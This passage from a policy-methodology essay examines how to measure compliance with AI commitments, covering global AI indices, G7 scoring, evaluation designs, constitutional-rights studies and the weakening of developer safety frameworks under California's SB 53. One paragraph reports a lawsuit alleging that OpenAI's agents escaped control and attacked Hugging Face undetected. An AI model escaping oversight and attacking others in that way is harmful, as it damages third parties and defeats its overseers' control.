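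HSToday's *GAO* describes a 2026 privacy review in which auditors compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. They found that the guidance didn't fully address eight of the ten. This finding concerns the text of the guidance, not whether agencies followed it.

### Two indices of countries

No other country's AI promises have had such detailed public scrutiny, so international comparisons rely on broad indices. A research centre in South Africa runs the Global Index on Responsible AI, which grades countries on human rights, AI governance and the capacity for responsible AI. Its first report, Global Index on Responsible AI (2024), separates evidence on government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors. Frameworks correspond roughly to the UN office's structural indicators, and actions to its process indicators.

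IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* states that 160 researchers gathered the evidence for the first edition, which covered 138 countries and jurisdictions. Global Center on AI Governance (2024) reported that 39% of the countries had a national AI strategy, but that most of these strategies weren't enforceable.

The second edition appeared on 8 July 2026 and covers 135 countries. It found that strategies, laws and international commitments are spreading faster than enforcement, oversight and transparency rules, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Decoupling would produce this pattern, but so would a normal delay, because a government has to pass a law before anyone can enforce it. Comparing countries three or four years after each adopted its law would help distinguish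 the two.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release from the EU-Africa Chamber, describes a widening gap between countries with enforceable rules and countries that still rely on non-binding principles. This gap concerns how binding countries' commitments are rather than how well they comply with them.

The index has other weaknesses as a measure of compliance. It had 160 researchers for 138 countries, which left little room for two local experts to score each country independently. It also counts the work of non-state actors, so active universities and campaigners can improve the record of a country whose government does little. The index also gives some credit for plans. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* reports that Nigeria ranked 38th in the world and first in Africa and was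 recognized for its work on AI literacy and children's rights, and it cites commitments in the country's 2025 strategy. A writer who had built a different index called all such methods "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol", but praised this one's openness in the 2024 report.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, publishes the other main index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. The 2025 edition covered 80 countries and sorted them into tiers. Some of its questions come in pairs, such as whether a country has endorsed the OECD principles and whether it is implementing them. The difference between the two answers is a crude measure of the compliance gap. Other questions concern public participation, independent oversight and the right to algorithmic transparency.

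CAIDP also trains people in AI policy, and its research network has about 2,000 participants in more than 120 countries, according to CAIDP's slides on the 2026 edition. Its members can read documents in many languages but may differ widely in experience. "Implementing" is also much harder to judge than "endorsed", and two people could disagree about how much activity is enough. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* acknowledges that several reviewers asked for a more detailed treatment of human rights. CAIDP campaigns for some of the policies it scores, such as an international AI treaty, so a government that disagrees with those policies may score badly without breaking a promise.

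Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* names implementation and enforcement as the main challenges in the 2025 edition. The South African index reported similar challenges a year later. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) describes what appears to be CAIDP's 2026 edition, which placed the United States in the middle of the ranking, possibly because individual states passed laws while the White House concentrated on deregulation. If so, the United States received credit for the work of state governments that had never made the federal government's promises.

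### Scoring summit promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto comes closer to measuring a compliance gap, because it starts from the exact words that leaders agreed. Each member gets +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The G20 Research Group uses the same scale for the larger G20. The Toronto group also converts its scores to percentages:

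percentage = 50 × (score + 1)

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, applied the scale to 20 of the 148 promises from the June 2025 summit in Canada. The average was +0.61, or 80%. Two of the 20 were explicitly about AI.

| Promise | Members at +1 | Members at 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 6 | Japan, United States | +0.75 (88%) |
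| Adopt AI for secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 6 | Japan, United Kingdom | +0.75 (88%) |

The percentages overstate how well governments keep their promises. A group of eight members would score 50% if every member started work on a promise and none finished. For both AI promises, 75% of members complied fully, which is easier to interpret than the score of 88%.

Both promises are also about using more AI, which these governments wanted to do anyway. A government can "sustain" investment by not cutting it. The scores therefore provide no evidence about whether G7 members keep promises that restrain them, such as promises to limit surveillance or protect people from automated decisions.

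Scott's *G7 France* reports that the 2025 summit made 70 commitments on digital technology, of which just over 67%, or about 47, concerned AI. The researchers scored roughly one in 23 of these AI commitments, so the result depends heavily on which ones they chose. G7 Research Group's *G7 France* puts long-run compliance with digital commitments at 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects. The yearly figures published with it imply an average of at least 75%, so the difference between digital and other commitments is too small to rely on.

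The analysts use public documents and media reports, and invite corrections. Their scale is coarse, so a member that has funded one pilot project and a member that has nearly finished can both get 0. A second score for how demanding each promise was would help more than extra grades on the scale, because it would show when a high average came from easy promises.

### Allowing for what a government can afford

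All these measures hold rich and poor countries to the same standard. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI), a nonprofit, offers an alternative for economic and social rights such as health and education. It compares each country with the best results that countries at a similar income have achieved. If zero is the lowest possible result, the adjusted score is

100 × (the country's result / the best result at that income)

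The same sum could apply to AI. Suppose an evaluator knows what share of each government's automated systems have a working appeal route.

| | Share with an appeal route | Best at that income | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorer country | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Richer country | 60% | 95% | 63% |

The poorer country does more with its resources, even though the richer one protects more people. International law offers some support for this reasoning. The main UN treaty on economic and social rights requires each state to act to the maximum of its available resources, so richer states must do more.

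Critics object that adjusting for income excuses poor conduct. Losing a benefit because of a software error does no less harm in a poor country. The benchmark is also based on what other governments have done. If every low-income government neglected appeals, the best result might be 10%, and a country that reached it would score 100. Income also depends partly on how a government behaves, so a corrupt regime that impoverished its country would face an easier test.

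The objection is even stronger for promises. A government knows its own budget when it makes a commitment and can promise less if it can't afford more. Lowering the standard afterwards would allow for poverty twice. The income-adjusted score is therefore better used to explain a compliance gap than to correct it. HRMI publishes both income-adjusted scores and scores measured against the best results at any income, and an evaluator of AI promises should do the same.

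Income is also a poor guide to administrative capacity. The United States is one of the richest countries, yet Lawrence and colleagues blamed its record mainly on a lack of expertise and leadership. Comparing similar agencies within a country may reveal more. The 24 biggest US agencies all published a compliance plan in 2024, but only six of the 11 other large ones published a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. Smaller agencies have fewer specialists, which supports the capacity explanation, though the White House may also have pressed them less.

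The resources a promised action requires also help in judging why a government didn't carry it out. Training reviewers for thousands of appeals takes money and people, so a poor country's failure to do it is weak evidence of its intentions. Lack of capacity is a much weaker excuse when the task requires few resources, such as telling agencies which of them have to write plans for regulating AI. GAO recommended in 2023 that the White House's science office do this. The office disagreed, and by July 2024 GAO had heard of no progress.

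## Testing whether a commitment changes conduct

Many governments and companies promise things they already do, so they can keep a promise that had no effect on their conduct. Suppose ten AI developers test their models for bioweapons risks and ten others don't. If the first ten sign a pledge to run such tests and the others refuse, every signer will keep its word and the signers will look more careful than the rest, even though the pledge didn't change what any developer does.

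Researchers call this problem *selection*. Actors choose whether to commit, and the reasons for their choice also affect how they behave. Selection also limits what Fariss's corrected data can show about the torture convention.

The White House commitments raise the same problem. The July 2023 signatories' disclosures averaged 69.0% and the September signatories' averaged 44.6%, but the study has no scores from before July 2023. The two invented histories below fit these scores equally well.

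| Possible history | July group before signing | September group before signing | July group's gain | September group's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The groups already differed | 65% | 40% | 4 points | 4.6 points |
| The groups started level | 40% | 40% | 29 points | 4.6 points |

The first history is more plausible, since signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain a difference of 24 points. Researchers could partly rebuild the missing baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to archived web pages from before July 2023. The study would still have no comparison group of companies that made no promise, because all 16 companies in it had signed.

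### Four designs and what they assume

| Design | What the evaluator compares | What has to be true | Main problem with AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | One firm's conduct before and after it signs | Nothing else changed its conduct at that time | Models, laws and public pressure change every few months |
| Signers and similar non-signers | How much each group's conduct changed | Both groups would have changed equally without the promise | Few leading developers refuse to sign |
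| Staggered signing | Firms that have signed and firms that sign later | Firms didn't time their signing to fit their conduct | Most White House signatories joined within two months of one another |
| Promised and unpromised practices | Two sets of practices within one firm | Both sets would have changed equally without the promise | Firms promise what they already plan to improve |

Comparing signers with non-signers works best with scores from before and after the signing:

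effect = (signers' later score − their earlier score) − (non-signers' later score − their earlier score)

If signers' scores rose from 50% to 70% while non-signers' rose from 30% to 45%, the estimated effect of signing is 5 points, the difference between the two increases. Looking only at the signers would give 20 points, and comparing only the later scores would give 25. Several earlier scores are better than one because they show whether the two groups were moving in parallel before anyone signed.

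Comparing firms that signed a commitment at different times helps show whether signing changes conduct, as long as the timing depends on something unrelated to each firm's conduct, such as when its invitation arrived. The comparison is misleading if a firm builds a testing programme first and signs once it is ready, because the programme can then look like a result of signing.

Comparing promised and unpromised practices within the same firm controls for differences between firms, such as size and leadership. However, a firm might keep a promise by taking staff away from something it never promised. If promised practices rose from 50% to 60% and unpromised ones fell from 50% to 40%, the estimated effect would be 20 points, even though the firm's overall conduct had not improved. An evaluator should therefore report both changes as well as the difference between them.

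No design can fully make up for the small number of developers. Suppose that six of 12 developers sign a pledge, and that the changes in developers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The pledge would have to raise scores by about 27 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test would usually miss a real improvement of 10 points.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared how developers announced eight revisions of their safety frameworks. Three came with a general announcement and five with a list of changes. The share of changes left unidentified was about eight percentage points higher for the general announcements. But there are only 56 ways to divide eight revisions into groups of three and five, and about 13% of them produce a gap at least that large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

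### Rights with an organisation behind them

Studies of constitutions have enough cases for these designs to work better. For their 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, Chilton and Mila Versteeg recorded the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and did case studies in countries such as Russia, Poland and Tunisia. Chilton describes the data in a piece of the same name.

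The book covers eight rights. People typically exercise three of them through an organisation: the right to unionise, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion. The other five are free speech, free movement, protection from torture, education and healthcare. Chilton and Versteeg expected governments to respect the first three more, because unions, parties and churches have the means and the motive to defend them.

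*Empirical Constitutional Studies*, Dyevre's (2023) review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, describes their main test. For each right, they compared violations before and after a country added it to its constitution. They compared that change with the change in countries that lacked the right or left their constitutions alone over an 11-year period. If those countries improve just as much, something other than the new right, such as international pressure, probably caused the improvement.

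The three organisational rights were associated with better practice, and the other five were not. Chilton and Versteeg explain this in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* by describing two obstacles to punishing a government. Citizens have to agree that it broke the constitution, and enough of them then have to act together, which can be dangerous. A union can persuade its members that the government did so and assure them that others will join a protest.

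Individuals defending free speech often lack that help. In survey experiments, the researchers told Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution, and told Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Neither message changed support for the policy it addressed much.

If exactly three of the eight rights worked and organisations made no difference, there would be a one in 56 chance (about 2%) that they would be these three. This calculation is meaningful only if the researchers chose the categories before seeing the results. They had at least proposed the distinction before the book, in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, a working paper on six political rights. The calculation also treats the rights as independent, but they aren't, because a government that bans parties is likely to harass unions too.

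Selection also remains possible, because a country with strong unions is more likely both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them. The control group helps if the unions' strength stayed constant, but not if they were gaining power when the country added the right. Dyevre considers the evidence the strongest yet on whether constitutional rights work, but warns against treating the findings as settled before others replicate them.

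Linos examined whether the theory held early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Religious freedom and union rights seemed somewhat less threatened than free movement and education, though the pattern was much weaker for political parties. Restricting movement and closing schools are obvious ways to slow a virus, so these findings only mildly support the theory.

Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that organisations sometimes lose. They compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but can't stop one determined to repress people.

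### AI promises that someone can defend

Promising to hire an outside auditor, unlike promising only to test a model before release, creates someone with a reason to object if the developer skips the test. The auditor has a contract, a reputation and some access to records. But the developer usually pays the auditor and can replace it, whereas a government doesn't choose who leads an independent union. An auditor would be more like an independent union if the developer couldn't dismiss it on its own and the auditor could publish its findings.

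A protected reporting channel gives each employee a right, but unlike a union, it leaves an employee who uses it to act alone. If the channel had its own staff, or if employees had an association that could take up complaints, that staff or association could defend the promise. An executive in charge of risk could also defend it from inside the company. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework documented such a role in detail, and most of the twelve frameworks didn't mention one.

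Developers can also weaken their promises to involve outsiders. Zhu found that an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change in its 12-item list of changes. Nobody has yet tested whether promises to involve outsiders survive revisions better than other promises, though Zhu's collection of old and new texts would make that fairly easy to check.

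### Whether more promises mean weaker ones

An AI developer that makes many promises might neglect more of them. Chilton and Versteeg's 2025 paper on rights inflation supports this idea, but the constitutional compliance database shows no significant correlation between the number of rules in a constitution and compliance.

The 2025 paper has the better design. Chilton and Versteeg followed each country from five years before it adopted a new constitution to ten years after. They compared 23 constitutions that had at least 55 rights with 73 that had fewer. The two groups' human rights scores had moved in parallel before adoption, which makes it less likely that countries already in decline chose longer lists of rights.

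They also tried every percentile from the 50th to the 90th as the dividing line between long and short lists. Countries with longer lists did worse every time, but the difference was statistically significant only with dividing lines above roughly the 65th percentile. This suggests that any harm comes from very long lists.

Parallel trends before the constitution was adopted don't rule out another cause that arose at the same time. A country in upheaval may write a long list of rights to satisfy many groups, then become more repressive because of the upheaval. The score also mostly measures killings, torture and political imprisonment, so it can't show whether respect for each right on the list declined.

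The database's correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools 120 years in which constitutions gained rights and compliance rose. This shared trend could hide a negative relationship among countries in the same year. However, when the database's builders allowed for fixed differences between countries and between years, they found no evidence that governments comply less with longer constitutions. That result is harder to dismiss than the correlation, although it concerns a constitution's length rather than the number of rights it contains.

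The evidence suggests that very long lists may be harmful but gives little reason to worry about moderate ones. A government can often cite one right to restrict another, but an AI developer's promise to test for cyber risks gives it no excuse to skip its biological tests, unless the two kinds of test compete for the same staff.

### Dismissal clauses and oaths

Some constitutions allow the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates them, and some require leaders to swear to uphold them. The same analysis of the database found significantly higher compliance where a constitution had a dismissal clause, but no statistically significant effect of oaths.

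This fits the cheap-commitment model, since dismissal penalizes a breach and an oath adds only another promise. But the analysis doesn't prove that dismissal clauses work. Because it controls for fixed differences between countries, it relies on countries that added or dropped a clause, and they may have added it during a broader move to democracy that also improved compliance. Oaths had no significant effect in the analysis but may still have some effect, and the builders don't report a direct test of whether the effects of oaths and dismissal clauses differ. They suggest that others repeat the analysis with a stronger design.

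### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office every update to their framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

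Under SB 53, the penalty for a breach is a fine on the company, not the dismissal of its chief executive, so the law is only loosely comparable to a dismissal clause. The total fine may also be modest. Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as one violation. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of omitting risk tiers in four categories for three releases. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million, and if each missing tier did, it would be $12 million. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine by releasing a model early would need another reason to comply.

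The chance that a breach will be discovered matters at least as much. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers still have little incentive to mislead, because their published documents leave a record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. That deterrent works only if somebody discovers that the claim is false. The paper also mentions the confidential quarterly reports that developers must already produce on catastrophic risk from internal use of AI. These reports could help regulators discover breaches that the public can't see.

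In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the escape it had disclosed that July, in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, although breaking an unpublished policy wouldn't count towards a compliance gap.

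Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. The court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true. But the case shows that public promises carried some legal risk even without SB 53, so a study can't treat January 2026 as the date when that risk began.

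### Signs that firms weakened their texts

A developer that faces fines for breaking its framework can follow it more closely or promise less. Zhu's study offers the best evidence so far on whether developers promise less. It traced individual commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks, six from before SB 53 took effect and six from after. Language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. The models were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's own framework was among the texts.

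Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The figure was 78% before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. But this share can fall even if developers weaken more commitments, so comparing the number weakened with the total in the older texts would also help.

| Period of the revision | Share of existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated | The same, leaving out Anthropic |
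| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2026 | 41% | 33% |
| 2026 | 45% | 32% |

These shares, calculated from Zhu's counts, don't clearly show that the law made a typical revision weaker, but they don't rule out an effect. Developers knew from September 2025 that the law was coming, so they may have made some of the earlier revisions with it in mind. Revisions also became more frequent in 2026, which could mean more weakening per year even if each revision weakened a similar share of promises. Rapid progress in AI may explain the faster pace just as well as the law does.

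Some developers responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and Zhu found that one of its clauses follows the statute almost word for word. When Anthropic rewrote its main policy in 2026, it moved its security-audit commitments into the compliance framework without mentioning this in its account of the changes. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

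Separate documents could just be tidier, but they could also let a developer keep its ambitious promises in a text it believes the law doesn't cover and put cautious ones in the text that regulators enforce. An evaluator who tracked only one document would either miss the moved promises or record them as deleted.

Disclosures under California's training data law, AB 2013, illustrate how vague a required text can be. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI posted a short, high-level description of its data sources, and Google posted a similarly brief statement covering services from advertising to its Gemini models. Readers learned little from either about what was in the data.

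### A study that could detect both effects

A study of SB 53 would need to measure developers' conduct separately from the wording of their frameworks, using a fixed list of promises. The researchers could list every promise in the frameworks in force on 1 March 2025, before the law passed, and keep scoring all of them even after a developer deletes one.

Suppose a developer has made 20 promises and is keeping 12. After the law takes effect, it deletes five of the eight promises it was breaking and starts keeping one of the other three.

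| Measure | Before the law | After the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of its current promises kept | 12/20 = 60% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Share of its original promises kept | 12/20 = 60% | 13/20 = 65% |

Only 5 points of the 27-point rise in the current score come from better conduct, and the other 22 come from deleting promises. Every quarter, one team should score the wording and another should score the conduct, without seeing each other's results. The wording team should search all of a developer's public documents to tell whether a promise was moved or deleted.

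The study also needs to compare changes in the framework promises with changes in promises that SB 53 doesn't enforce. The White House commitments include some, such as a promise to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems. If developers weakened those other promises just as much after 2025, the law probably wasn't the reason they weakened their frameworks.

| Wording of framework promises | Conduct on framework promises | Likely explanation |
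| --- | --- | --- |
| No weaker | Better | The law improved conduct |
| Weaker | No better | Developers avoided the law by rewriting their promises |
| Weaker | Better | Both effects occurred |
| No weaker | No better | The law had little effect, or the study was too small to detect it |

SB 53 may also lead developers to publish more about what they already do, which would look like better conduct. Illinois's audits could help correct for this if auditors examined internal records from 2025 as well as current ones. Developers would have to preserve those records, and the law would have to let auditors use them for this purpose.

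Regulators could learn even more by randomly choosing which promises auditors will examine closely and telling developers in advance. With 12 developers and 40 promises each, they could assign half of the 480 promises to close audits. If developers normally kept 60% of their promises, and kept or broke each one independently, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 13 percentage points, roughly half the 27 points needed when comparing six signers with six non-signers. This experiment would measure the effect of expecting an audit, not of making a promise. Auditors would also need to check some of the remaining promises without warning, in case developers had neglected those to prepare for the announced audits.
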